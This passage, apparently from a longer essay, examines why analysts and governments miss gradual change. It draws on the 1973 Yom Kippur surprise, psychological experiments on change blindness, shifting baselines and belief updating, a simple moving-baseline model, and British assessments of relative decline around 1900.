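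Conditioning also explains little about the Syrian front. Officials at the meeting of 3 October had a fixed baseline, because they could compare aerial photographs with those from the spring, and the number of forward tanks had more than tripled. Shalev attributed the increase to Syrian fear of an Israeli attack, because Israel had shot down about a dozen Syrian fighters on 13 September. The baseline did not help because officials were sure that Egypt would not fight and that Syria would not fight alone, so they could find a harmless explanation for any number of Syrian tanks.

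Very few people could have supplied the precise intelligence Dahl recommends. Egyptian platoon commanders learned of the war six hours before it began. When Israel questioned its prisoners afterwards, 95 percent said they had found out that morning. Marwan was one of the few who knew more, and he met the head of the Mossad in London on the evening of 5 October. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*, his warning reached Israel at four in the morning, ten hours before the attack. Mobilisation began about five hours later, and the first reservists were just arriving at their bases when the fighting started.

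### Whether such failures are inevitable

Several theories of surprise drew on this case. Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable, from premises that run roughly as follows:

1. The evidence before an attack is ambiguous, and collecting more of it brings in more noise as well as more signals.
2. Analysts have to interpret ambiguous evidence through their existing beliefs, and they cannot abandon a belief each time a report contradicts it.
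3. Leaders make the final judgment, and they have little time and policies of their own to defend.
4. Reforms that reduce one kind of error tend to increase another, or lose their force as the memory of the failure fades. Planning for the worst case, for example, means more false alarms.

Betts concluded that governments can improve their record only modestly and should prepare to survive some surprises.

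The events of 1973 support the second premise well, since the concept had been right for several years. They support the first premise less well because, although troop movements at the canal were ambiguous, by 5 October the Soviet evacuation and the deployments on both fronts were hard to explain except as preparations for war. As for the third premise, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan shared the directorate's low opinion of Arab armies, so he had little reason to challenge its estimate.

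The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from after the war. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, recommended that the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry build up their own analysis to challenge Military Intelligence. Brookings judges that this reform had failed by 1982, when Military Intelligence was reluctant to challenge the Mossad's view of its Christian allies in Lebanon. A similar fixed assumption preceded the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Grønning and Stenslie, writing for KCSI, an intelligence studies centre in London, cite an account in which Israeli intelligence assumed that Hamas would avoid aggression likely to provoke a counterattack, so its senior officers disregarded reports of preparations. The Israeli army's own investigations, which it summarised publicly in February 2025, similarly found that commanders had believed Hamas was deterred and did not want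 a full-scale war.

Even if all four premises are true, failure is "inevitable" only in the sense that a service will almost certainly miss an attack eventually. A service that misses one attack in ten has about a 65 percent chance of missing at least one of the next ten. It is still far better than a service that misses half of them, and its record does not show that any particular failure was unavoidable.

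Michael Handel described the difficulty as a set of paradoxes in works including *Intelligence and the Problem of Strategic Surprise* (1984). A successful warning can look like a false alarm. In May, for example, Israel could not be sure whether Sadat had never meant to attack or had changed his mind. A service that has often been right is questioned less, so its next mistake does more damage. And the riskier an operation appears, the less the victim expects it, which makes it less risky for the attacker. Egypt benefited from this because its weakness was the main reason Israelis ruled out an attack.

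Ephraim Kam, who later headed analysis at the directorate, tried to explain why analysts hold on to a conception. He wrote that the error of 1973 began with a belief that the Arabs would not attack for two or three years, and that analysts adapted every new development to that belief. Experiments have found the same habit in ordinary people. Kam also described a social cause, in which leaders help create a climate of opinion that influences analysts, whose reports then seem to confirm what the leaders think. A national consensus of this kind is very hard to dislodge. The social cause explains the confidence shared by Meir, Dayan and the directorate, but it explains less well why some analysts disagreed. The Jordan desk officer, Lieutenant Colonel Zusia Keniezer, told Shalev that Hussein's message meant war with Egypt and Syria, and Shalev called him an alarmist.

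Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli scholar of the war, puts much more weight on individuals. In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), he argued that Israel had enough information to mobilise in time, but that Zeira and a few colleagues kept it from having its proper effect. Zeira declined to switch on secret listening equipment that might have confirmed Egypt's plans and, by Bar-Joseph's account, let his superiors believe that it was working. By 5 October, five of the directorate's six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war certain or highly likely, but the leaders who received the directorate's estimates did not know this. Bar-Joseph and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski attributed such conduct to a strong need for cognitive closure, a desire for a firm answer and a reluctance to reconsider it.

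The Agranat Commission also held the intelligence director, Zeira, primarily responsible, as Avi Shlaim noted in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976), and Zeira lost his post. He later blamed the Mossad for running Marwan, whom he believed to be a double agent, though most experts who have studied the evidence think Marwan was genuine. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* also traces the "concept" explanation to the commission, and points out that nobody can plan without working assumptions.

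Bar-Joseph's argument is the stronger one for the last week before the war. A different director could have switched on the equipment and reported that most of his specialists disagreed with him, and ministers might then have called up the reserves a day or two earlier. The argument is less convincing for the preceding year, when the directorate failed to notice that Sadat had changed his plan. Replacing one man would not obviously have corrected an assumption that the army, the ministers and the American government all shared.

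### Acting on doubtful warning

Copple finds the error in Israel's war plans as well as in its intelligence estimates. American practice distinguishes ambiguous warning, which comes from an enemy's military preparations, from unambiguous warning, which should come in the last days before an attack. Planners tend to treat unambiguous warning as certain to come. Copple describes a meeting at which American officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what the term meant and disagreed more at the end than at the start. Israel's plans assumed that unambiguous warning would come 48 hours before an attack. Copple recommends plans that take effect on ambiguous warning, depending on the enemy's posture and readiness.

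The two fronts in 1973 offer some support for this. Elazar accepted that war was unlikely, but he sent a tank battalion to the Golan on 26 September and the rest of its brigade on 5 October. Gawrych believes these reinforcements saved the Heights from capture. In the Sinai, the commander waited for a definite warning and then relied on it too closely. Marwan had said the attack would come at six in the evening, so the armoured units had orders to begin their final deployment at four, but the Egyptians attacked at five past two.

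But Israel had also acted on ambiguous warning in May, and that alert made the next one harder to justify. Copple does not estimate the burden of repeated alerts or explain how officials would keep taking them seriously, so the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks remains. Elazar's reinforcements partly avoided this trade-off because moving one brigade is far less disruptive than calling up reservists, so a government can do it more often.

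## Experiments on noticing slow change and revising beliefs

The American review of the 1973 war also reported that analysts, by their own account, often compared the day's reports with the previous day's and wrote up the result in haste, without considering the accumulated evidence as a whole. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, quotes the passage in *Perception*, a chapter of his *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, and uses laboratory research to explain why the habit is dangerous. Unlike historians of the war, psychologists can repeat a test with different people, change the order of the evidence, and know the right answer in advance.

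### Drawings that change by small steps

Heuer's main illustration is a series of drawings that Gerald Fisher devised in 1967, in which a man turns into a woman in small steps. People who see only one of the middle drawings are equally likely to report a man or a woman. People who start the series at the man's end keep seeing a man long after a newcomer would see a woman, and those who start at the woman's end make the opposite mistake.

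Heuer concluded that "new information is assimilated to existing images". He thought this explained why gradual change often goes unnoticed, and why an analyst new to a country may see something that colleagues have overlooked for ten years. He quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held that the tendency is stronger when the information is ambiguous and when people are confident in their view and committed to it. Long service can increase both confidence and commitment. Heuer added that once analysts have put a judgment in writing, they and their office also have an interest in maintaining it.

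Heuer does not report how many people saw the drawings or how many steps the error lasted. Some readers of *Perceptual Entropy and Frozen Estimates*, a forum post that reproduces the series, described what they saw. One stopped seeing the man at about the sixth drawing and, going backwards, stopped seeing the woman at about the fourth, which fits Heuer's account. Another stopped seeing the man at about the fourth and the woman at about the sixth, and so showed no lag. A few comments are very weak evidence, but they suggest that the effect varies from person to person.

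Two other experiments in the chapter are closer to an analyst's work. Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some of which had been altered to have red spades or black hearts. People identified the normal cards faster and more accurately than the altered ones. Once they knew that altered cards existed, they got better at identifying them but still did worse than with normal cards, so being alert to a false expectation did not remove its effect.

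Bruner and Potter (1964) projected blurred pictures of ordinary subjects, such as a dog on grass or a fire hydrant, and slowly brought them into focus. People who started with a blurrier picture, or looked at the blur for longer, needed a sharper picture to recognise the subject. Heuer suggested that viewers form a tentative guess and grow more confident in it while the picture is still too blurred to contradict it. He wrote that, if the result applies to intelligence, analysts who follow a problem from the first vague reports may be at a disadvantage to policymakers who first look at it later, when the evidence is better.

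### Missing a change in full view

Viewers of Fisher's drawings misinterpret each picture they see. People can also fail to notice that anything has changed, a failure psychologists call change blindness. Until 2000, every published demonstration of it had hidden the change behind an interruption, such as an eye movement, a film cut or a blank screen. Most researchers assumed that a change would draw attention if nothing interrupted the view.

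Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) tested that assumption in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*. They made pairs of photographs that differed in one detail, such as whether a house had a chimney, and turned each pair into a 12-second film in which one picture smoothly dissolved into the other. A comparison group saw the first picture for about 11 seconds, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the second picture. Both groups knew that something would change and clicked where they thought it had. A separate group saw only one picture from each pair and guessed what might change.

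| Condition | Object appeared or disappeared | Object changed colour |
|---|---|---|
| Instant swap (9 people) | 97% located | 92% located |
| Gradual change (11 and 12 people) | 64% | 31% |
| Change behind a blank screen (13 and 12 people) | 57% | 41% |
| Guessing from one picture (11 and 12 people) | 16% | 20% |

The main result is the large gap between instant and gradual changes. The groups were small, and the difference between 64 and 57 percent could easily be due to chance. The difference between 31 and 41 percent was barely statistically significant. Since guessing alone located about a fifth of the colour changes, people probably saw fewer than 31 percent of them happen.

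Simons and colleagues had expected colour changes to be harder to detect in the gradual films. A half-faded chimney looks wrong in a photograph, but a wall halfway between two colours looks normal. Military growth is usually more like the wall, since a force of 150 missiles looks no stranger than one of 100 or 200. The altered area ranged from less than 1 percent to about 12 percent of the picture, and its size was not reliably related to detection.

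The researchers suggested that people watching the films may have made little effort to memorise the scene because they trusted that any visible change would catch their attention, while those who expected a blank screen knew they would have to remember it. One woman in a pilot study worked this out for herself. She studied the opening picture, closed her eyes until the film had ended, and then looked for differences from the picture she remembered.

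### Baselines that move between generations

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described what he called the shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes as normal the fish stocks that existed when its members began their careers, and measures later losses from that point. Stocks have shrunk by the time the next generation starts work, so its baseline is lower. Each generation may therefore measure its own losses correctly while nobody measures the whole decline. Pauly was writing about trained people with data, which brings his argument closer to intelligence work than most laboratory research, but his short essay did not test it.

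In 2005, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues surveyed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. They asked which species and fishing grounds had once been plentiful and were now depleted. Old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young ones. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, although older people in the same area remembered them.

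*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of how people of different ages perceived their environment. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction, meaning they remembered a healthier environment or perceived more decline. This was true of 22 of the 23 such measures for the depletion of natural resources, mainly fish, and 24 of the 31 for climate.

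These counts do not measure how large the differences were. All the studies compared people of different ages at a single time, so none tracked how the same people's baselines moved. Older people may remember the past as better than it was, but Soga and Gaston think this is unlikely to explain much, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment really had deteriorated. They also warn that fisheries researchers who found no difference between generations may not have published their results.

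Pauly's and Heuer's arguments concern different judgments, though they seem to support opposite staffing policies. Heuer valued a newcomer's fresh look, while Pauly's newcomers did not know what had been lost. A newcomer may be better at recognising what a rival's force has become, and a veteran may be better at remembering how small it used to be. An office that rotates its analysts often may therefore gain fresh interpretations but lose track of the starting point, unless it keeps the old figures where new staff will use them.

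### The arithmetic of a moving baseline

A simple model shows how much a moving baseline can hide. Suppose that a quantity grows by *g* in each period. An observer compares it with a baseline, perceives the difference as the change, and then moves the baseline a fraction *a* of the way towards the new value. The part of the gap left over is 1 − *a*, and the next period's growth adds *g* to it. If *D* is the perceived change, then:

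new *D* = (1 − *a*) × old *D* + *g*

The perceived change, *D*, stops rising when it reaches *g*/*a*. If growth is 10 per period (*g* = 10) and the baseline closes half the gap each time (*a* = 0.5), the limit is 20.

| Period | Total rise | Baseline used, measured from the start | Perceived change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 30.6 | 19.4 |
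| 10 | 100 | 80.0 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 200 | 180.0 | 20.0 |

By period 20 the quantity has risen by 200, but the observer perceives a change of only 20, about the same as in period 5. An observer who raises the alarm at a change of 25 will never do so, however long the growth continues. With *a* = 1, the observer compares each figure only with the last one and always perceives a change of 10. With *a* = 0, the baseline never moves, so the observer perceives the full 200.

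The result is similar for percentage growth. If a force grows by a proportion *r* each year, it settles at a proportion *r*/*a* above the baseline. The invented missile force that grows by 8 percent a year would never look more than 16 percent larger than normal to an observer whose baseline closes half the gap each year, so it would not trigger a warning set at 20 percent.

Conservative updating follows the same equation, with the analyst's last estimate in place of the baseline, so the estimate eventually trails steady growth by a constant amount. But the two errors need opposite corrections. An analyst should move estimates of the present quickly towards new evidence and hardly move the baseline for judging total change, which is impossible if last year's estimate serves as both.

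### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, estimated how fast people's sense of normal temperature changes. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent by 12.8 million people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and picked out those about the weather. For each county and week, they compared the number of weather posts with the current temperature, the average for that week in 1981–1990, and the temperatures of the previous 15 years. Some places and seasons had warmed or cooled more than others, so they could test whether people remarked less on unusual temperatures they had recently experienced.

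In cold seasons, people at first commented more than usual on a week 3°C colder than in the 1980s, but after more than five years of such weeks they no longer did. Extra comment on unusual heat in humid places faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. The best-fitting baseline was an average of the weather two to eight years earlier, with most weight on the weather two to four years earlier.

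In the moving-baseline model, how much warmer than normal the present seems depends on the average age of the weather people remember. If that age is about four years and the climate warms by 0.05°C a year, the present will always seem about 0.2°C warmer than normal, even after 80 years and 4°C of warming. Ordinary year-to-year variation would often hide such a small difference. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to high-emissions climate projections, they found that an average of 26 percent of the years in this century would be cooler than people would expect.

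To check whether people commented less because they had adapted and the weather no longer troubled them, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention weather. Unusual cold and humid heat made the wording more negative, and this effect persisted after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperature. The number of posts is still an imperfect measure of perception, because people may know that winters have changed but have nothing new to say about it, and news coverage may influence what they discuss.

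People can underrate a trend even when the whole record is in front of them and they don't have to rely on memory. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, compared two ways of presenting the same warming. As they explain in *Informing the Boiling Frog*, some participants saw a chart of a fictional town's winter temperatures, and others saw a chart of whether its lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two sets of data. Across the experiments, which had 799 participants in all, those who saw the lake chart judged the impact of climate change to be greater by 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about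 61 percent of the time.

In follow-up work with 398 participants, people were more likely to report a sudden shift when they looked at the yes-or-no chart, and they agreed more closely about when it had happened. Liu and colleagues call the shift an illusion because the underlying change was gradual. The illusion may be useful for their aim of countering public apathy. An intelligence service has more reason to be careful, because yes-or-no thresholds can make a slow trend visible but can also make a steady programme look as if it has suddenly accelerated.

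### Two bags of chips

An analyst who notices a piece of evidence must still decide how far to revise a belief. Ward Edwards, a psychologist who studied this problem in the 1960s, gave the standard example. One bag contains 70 percent red chips and 30 percent blue, and another contains 30 percent red and 70 percent blue. Someone tosses a coin to choose a bag, then draws 12 chips, replacing each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. What is the probability that they came from the mostly red bag?

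A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the other, so each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3. Each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7. Four of the red chips cancel the four blue ones, which leaves four:

odds = (7/3)⁸ × (3/7)⁴ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6 to 1

That is a probability of about 97 percent. Edwards's typical subject answered between 70 and 80 percent. An answer of 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3, would be right after one red chip, and 80 percent would be right after about 1.6. The subjects had four chips' worth of evidence but revised their beliefs as if they had one or two.

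In *Conservatism in human information processing*, first published in 1968, Edwards found that people changed their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to the correct answer under Bayes' rule, but by too little. He called this pattern conservatism. As a rough guide, he wrote, people needed between two and five observations to change their opinions as much as a single observation should have.

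Underweighting evidence has serious consequences when the evidence arrives in small pieces. In the earlier example of a hidden build-up, 29 weak but independent reports raised the probability of a build-up to about 50 percent. An analyst who gives each report a third of its proper weight will reach only about 3 percent after the same 29 reports, and will need 87 to reach 50 percent.

But that calculation may be too pessimistic. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, ran three experiments varying the starting probabilities, the amount of evidence and the strength of each piece. Conservatism stayed constant as evidence accumulated, but it shrank when each piece of evidence was weaker. People therefore come closest to giving proper weight to weak reports like those in the build-up example, and the example of the bags, whose chips are quite informative,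 probably exaggerates the error.

Psychologists disagreed about the cause. Some thought people underestimate the strength of the evidence from a single chip. Others thought people judge each chip well but combine the chips badly, for instance by averaging the evidence instead of adding it up. Averaging would be especially harmful when change is slow. Suppose an analyst thinks a build-up is 80 percent likely and receives an independent report that would raise an even chance to 60 percent. The report should raise the analyst's estimate to about 86 percent, but an analyst who averages will lower it.

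A third explanation is that the experiment itself produces the apparent conservatism. Subjects may avoid extreme answers, or may doubt that the draws are as independent as they were told. Outside the laboratory that doubt is often sensible, as with the overlapping clues of 1941. When clues overlap, it is not a mistake to revise an estimate by less than a calculation that assumes independence would require. A researcher who claims that real analysts update too conservatively therefore has to establish how independent their evidence was.

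### When people react too much

In the bag experiments, the truth stays fixed while evidence about it accumulates. Analysts also have to judge whether the truth itself has changed, as it did when Sadat chose a limited war. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) studied this problem in three experiments, two on estimating probabilities and one on making predictions. Subjects watched a sequence of coloured balls from a source that might switch from a mostly red mixture to a mostly blue one. The subjects knew how likely a switch was and how much the two mixtures differed.

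Invented numbers show how much this background information should matter. Suppose that the source begins mostly red, may switch before each draw, and produces a blue ball on the first draw. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that it has switched:

| Chance of a switch before the draw | Noisy evidence: mixtures 60/40 and 40/60 | Precise evidence: mixtures 90/10 and 10/90 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (stable setting) | 3% | 16% |
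| 20% (unstable setting) | 27% | 69% |

After the same blue ball is drawn, the correct probability that the system has changed can be anywhere from 3 to 69 percent, depending on how stable the system is and how precise the evidence is. Massey and Wu proposed that people respond mainly to the ball and only secondarily to the system that produced it, which they called system neglect. Someone who ignored the system entirely might answer 30 percent every time, which would be ten times too high in the stable setting with noisy evidence and less than half the correct figure in the unstable setting with precise evidence. The experiments reported in *Detecting Regime Shifts* showed this pattern, with over-reaction most common in stable settings with noisy evidence and under-reaction most common in unstable settings with precise evidence.

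Later researchers have built on the finding. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* fitted a model of system neglect to the answers of 30 individuals, and the model described both their underreactions and their overreactions well. Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023) extended the question from probability judgments to decisions about prices. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) studied learning in the original problem.

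Because of system neglect, a general instruction to revise estimates more boldly could do harm. If a rival seldom changes course and the evidence about it is poor, analysts who follow the instruction may report a new programme whenever they receive an ambiguous photograph. The same instruction would help analysts who have clear evidence about a rival that changes course often.

The theory does not fit 1973 easily. Egypt's strategy had been stable for years and most of the evidence was noisy, so system neglect would predict over-reaction, but Israeli Military Intelligence barely changed its assessment. The directorate was defending its own theory and had been right as recently as May, whereas the experiments' volunteers, who watched coloured balls, had no such stake in the answer. The experiments also concern sudden switches, while steady growth may have no moment at which one state replaces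 another. An analyst who looks for such a moment may overlook the trend.

### From volunteers to trained analysts

None of these experiments measured intelligence analysts at work. Simons and colleagues tested people who took part for course credit or six to seven dollars, and Moore and colleagues observed people who chose to post on Twitter. Heuer, who wrote most of his material between 1978 and 1986, selected psychological research that seemed relevant to intelligence and acknowledged that psychologists might find the result oversimplified.

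Analysts have some protection that the volunteers lacked. They can take more than 12 seconds, ask colleagues to check their reasoning and consult written records, which do not fade as memories of a cold winter do. But their task is harder in other ways. They rarely know how reliable their evidence is or how often rivals change course, whereas the laboratory subjects received this information in advance. Customers also want an interpretation within two or three days of an event, Heuer noted, so analysts commit themselves early, while the evidence is still unclear.

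In a foreword to Heuer's book, Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, wrote that expertise does not protect against such errors and that an expert's confidence can make the errors worse. But his argument relies partly on notorious failures, so it has the same weakness as other studies that leave out successes.

The research on baselines is a better comparison, because most of it is on people who know their subject. About 80 percent of the measures in Soga and Gaston's review came from fishers, farmers and others who depend on natural resources for a living. Of these measures, 50 showed a clear direction, and older people held the higher baseline in 43 of them. That is about the same proportion as in other groups, so practical knowledge did not prevent the effect. The evidence on professionals who set targets is thinner and less consistent. Soga and Gaston cite several papers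 to support the view that shifting baselines lead managers to aim too low, but they give a 2021 study of British nature reserves as a counterexample.

Conservatism also appeared in more realistic tasks, including one with a military setting, so it is not limited to experiments with bags of chips. Training has had mixed results. Phillips and Edwards found that people learned more when payment depended on their answers. Donnell and DuCharme's subjects became accurate when told the correct answers, but the improvement did not carry over to a different task. An analyst's experience on one problem may likewise not carry over to the next, especially since analysts often wait years to learn whether they were right.

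We can reasonably expect analysts to be prone to the same kinds of error, but not necessarily to the same degree. Edwards's two to five observations and Moore's two to eight years describe particular tasks and are not a sound basis for correcting an actual estimate. Measuring the error in intelligence work requires the analysts' own successive figures and a later count to compare them with. Historians have both for the American estimates of Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1972.

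## Britain, 1895–1905: how a government judged its relative decline

Around 1900 British ministers, officials and members of Parliament argued for years about whether their country was losing its lead over its rivals. They recorded which figures they trusted and why, but left no single series of estimates that a historian could check against a later count. In *The Weary Titan* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Friedberg used these records to examine how statesmen measure their country's relative power, notice it changing and adapt.

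### Two models of adjustment

Friedberg found two answers implicit in theories of international relations. In the calculative model, a government keeps statistics on its own and its rivals' resources, such as population, trade and warships. It notices shifts early and adjusts its policy in small, continuous steps. In the perceptual model, leaders rely on images of their own country and of others, formed largely from past events. They explain away small pieces of contrary evidence, so policy stays the same for years and then changes abruptly. Writers disagree about what changes these images. Robert Jervis emphasised sudden events, but Karl Deutsch and Richard Merritt found that even spectacular events seldom change opinion permanently, and that the full effect may not come until a new generation.

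Friedberg concluded that neither model fitted Britain. No office in London assessed national power as a whole. Officials debated the economy, public finance, the navy and the army separately, and in each debate they relied on a simple indicator that could mislead. Their assessments changed at different times in different fields, usually after long argument. Friedberg emphasizes the role of "change agents", middle- and upper-level officials whose views gradually moved away from the accepted one. Crises mattered because they led more people to listen to these officials. Even when officials agreed, the government sometimes lacked the political strength to act.

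### Industry and trade

Britain made 20 percent of the world's manufactured goods in 1860, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Why England Slipped*. The economic historian Paul Bairoch later estimated its share at 22.9 percent in 1880 and 18.5 percent in 1900, when the United States had reached 23.6 percent. Britain was losing about a fifth of a percentage point a year, but nobody at the time had such a series of figures. Britain had lost its lead in output per worker much earlier. Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain* puts American industry 50 percent ahead on this measure as early as 1870, and 100 percent ahead by the eve of the First World War.

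Politicians argued mainly from the trade returns, which recorded the value of imports and exports. Exports could grow while Britain's share of world output fell, and the returns did not measure productivity. Joseph Chamberlain, who left the cabinet in 1903 to campaign for protective tariffs, saw an industrial country in decline. Free traders replied, also correctly, that Britain was richer than ever.

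The historian Paul Kennedy, reviewing Friedberg's book in The New York Review of Books in 1989, described commission after commission on lost markets, technical education and investment. Chamberlain's campaign for tariffs nearly split the Conservative Party, but free trade survived. In Kennedy's view, it survived because most people were comfortable and saw little harm in the German and American economies growing twice as fast as Britain's. The public had heard the warning but rejected tariffs, and may have been right to, since it is far from clear that tariffs would have made British factories more productive.

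### Public finance

In finance, ministers made the opposite mistake and thought Britain weaker than it was. Annual spending on the navy had risen from £14 million in 1894 to £43 million in 1904, and they believed the country could afford little more. They based this on how much tax they thought people would tolerate, which they judged by customary rates, so they had little idea how much national income remained untaxed. Kennedy noted that government took less than 10 percent of the national product, and the budget was in surplus except during the Boer War of 1899–1902.

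The supposed limit influenced naval policy. Navy General Board recounts that Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, wanted reductions in 1904 for "the stability of national finance and credit". In March 1905 he told the House of Lords that a fleet equal to three rival powers was needless, if not impossible, according to The Spectator (1905). *The Navy Estimates* (Gisborne Times, 1905), a report of the debate, gives money as the reason.

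Few leaders challenged the limit directly, though Chamberlain's tariffs would have brought in new revenue. From 1909 a Liberal government raised income tax and death duties to pay for battleships and old-age pensions. The earlier ministers may have been right about what their own supporters would accept, but they mistook a political limit for an economic one.

### Sea power

In 1889 Britain adopted the two-power standard, which required its fleet to be larger than the next two combined. Churchill Archives Centre's *German naval threat* notes that the British had France and Russia in mind and did not yet consider Germany a serious naval power. In February 1904 the Admiralty's spokesman, Ernest Pretyman, told the House of Commons that the standard meant a reasonable probability of defeating any two other naval powers. Hansard (1904), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that he applied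 it only to battleships. The Admiralty based cruiser numbers on the amount of trade they had to protect.

Members of Parliament tested the claim with their own counts. Robert Yerburgh offered one in March, which Pretyman confirmed (Hansard, 1904). In August the Liberal member Edmund Robertson offered two more (Hansard, *Navy Estimates 1904-5*, 1904).

| What the speaker counted in 1904 | Britain | Rivals |
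|---|---|---|
| First- and second-class battleships, built and building (Pretyman) | 63 | France and Russia 64; France and Germany 61 |
| Battleships laid down since 1889 (Yerburgh) | 50 | France and Russia 48; Russia and Germany 53 |
| First-class battleships already in service (Robertson) | 49 | France, Germany and Russia 50 |
| Tons added to the fleet in nine years (Robertson) | 933,000 | France, Germany and Russia 847,000 |

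Pretyman counted one fewer ship in Britain's fleet than in the French and Russian fleets combined. Robertson counted nearly as many British ships as three other powers had together, and he asked for less shipbuilding. When another member asked for the tonnage, Pretyman did not have the figures at hand and did not think them supremely important. Sir Charles Dilke, a Liberal who favoured a strong navy, saw little value in any long list of "first-class" ships that differed in age and type.

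The counts also left out how well each navy could fight. The naval historian Matthew Seligmann shows in *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906* that British naval intelligence had a low opinion of both main rivals. Its attachés reported that Russia laid up its Black Sea Fleet for eight months of the year and that each new French minister cancelled his predecessor's plans. In 1900 the director of naval intelligence called the Russian navy "an artificial production" that could not survive a long struggle at sea.

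Admiral Sir John Fisher, who commanded the Mediterranean Fleet and would have had to fight the French and Russians, disagreed and asked for eight or nine more battleships. Selborne complained that Fisher's balance sheet gave Britain no assets and the enemy no liabilities. After Fisher took charge of the whole navy in 1904, the Admiralty's opinion of the French and Russian fleets, if anything, fell further. Seligmann attributes Fisher's change in outlook to his change of job, which is a reason not to treat any one official's estimate as the government's view.

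A more serious flaw was that the standard did not depend on how many naval powers there were. If Britain had 60 battleships and its only two rivals had 30 each, it would meet the standard with half the world's battleships. If three more countries then built 30 each, Britain would still meet the standard, but with only 29 percent. Something like this was happening as Germany, Japan and the United States built modern fleets. On Robertson's figures, Britain had 49 of the world's 129 first-class battleships, or 38 percent. Dilke told the Commons that the United States had effectively become the second naval power, yet Pretyman's count paired only European rivals.

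Britain adapted by giving up some seas. It made an alliance with Japan in 1902, withdrew from the Caribbean and moved its battle fleets towards the North Sea to face Germany. Friedberg calls this the surrender of worldwide supremacy and asks why it caused so little anguish. This may be partly because the official standard still gave a reassuring result. The government could keep the standard and change what it covered. By 1909 it was two powers plus 10 percent, and Hansard's *Pre-Dreadnought Battleships* records a member asking whether it included the United States. The answer mattered because Britain had 40 older first-class battleships, twice Germany's 20 but fewer than the 45 Germany and the United States had together.

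### Land power and India

The army's largest problem was defending India against Russia. Officials reduced it to the number of reinforcements India would need if Russian troops advanced through Afghanistan. That number rose as Russia extended its railways in Central Asia, and Britain, with its small volunteer army, had no obvious way to find the men.

The calculation drew attention to one frontier and away from a large war in Europe. Field Marshal Lord Roberts, a former commander-in-chief, campaigned for compulsory military training, but successive governments rejected conscription. Kennedy recounts that conditions in the inner cities also alarmed Roberts so much that he came to see social reform as a first step toward national defence.

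Evans writes in *Accidental catastrophe* that Japan's victory over Russia in 1904–5 eased Britain's worries about India and made Russia readier to settle its disputes with Britain. Britain and Russia reached an agreement in 1907. Ministers therefore never had to decide how to raise a mass army. In Friedberg's judgment, they refused to think realistically about large-scale land warfare despite clear warnings. In 1914 Britain had six infantry divisions ready for a war in which France and Germany each mobilised dozens.

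### How far the case goes

Britain's experience shows that governments can notice gradual shifts. Dilke described the rise of American sea power in open debate, and Chamberlain campaigned nationally on industrial decline. Their opponents seldom denied that rivals were growing, but disagreed about which figures mattered, whether the growth was dangerous and what it would cost to respond.

Friedberg chose a case in which the decline was real and the debate was reasonably open. He says scholars should also study real changes that went essentially unnoticed and feared declines that never happened. The British case is enough to disprove the claim that governments always miss gradual change, though it cannot show how often they notice it.

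It is also hard to say whether the British changed their minds too slowly. A review essay, *The foreign policy of a declining power* (1991), points out that laboratory experiments can measure people's changes of opinion against Bayes' rule, but Friedberg's case studies cannot. The objection is sound, because nobody knows how far one year's trade returns should have moved a chancellor's opinion.

### Russia before 1914: weak today, overwhelming tomorrow

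German views of Russia fit the perceptual model better, and they ended in alarm about Russia's growth. *Germany's View of Russia on the Eve of War* (Roads to the Great War, 2021) reprints part of a 1987 article in which the political scientist William Wohlforth traced these views through diplomatic and military papers. From Russia's defeat by Japan through the Balkan crisis of 1912, German leaders thought Russia too weak to fight. In October 1913 the Kaiser, relying on a second-hand report of a remark by the Tsar, said that he need not worry about Russia for six years.

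By May 1914 the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, was in despair about the future. Most German officials still had a low opinion of the existing Russian army, but Russia's economy was growing and the country had adopted a four-year rearmament programme. Moltke said that in two or three years his enemies would be so strong that he did not know how he could deal with them, and he urged a preventive war while Germany was still more or less a match for them.

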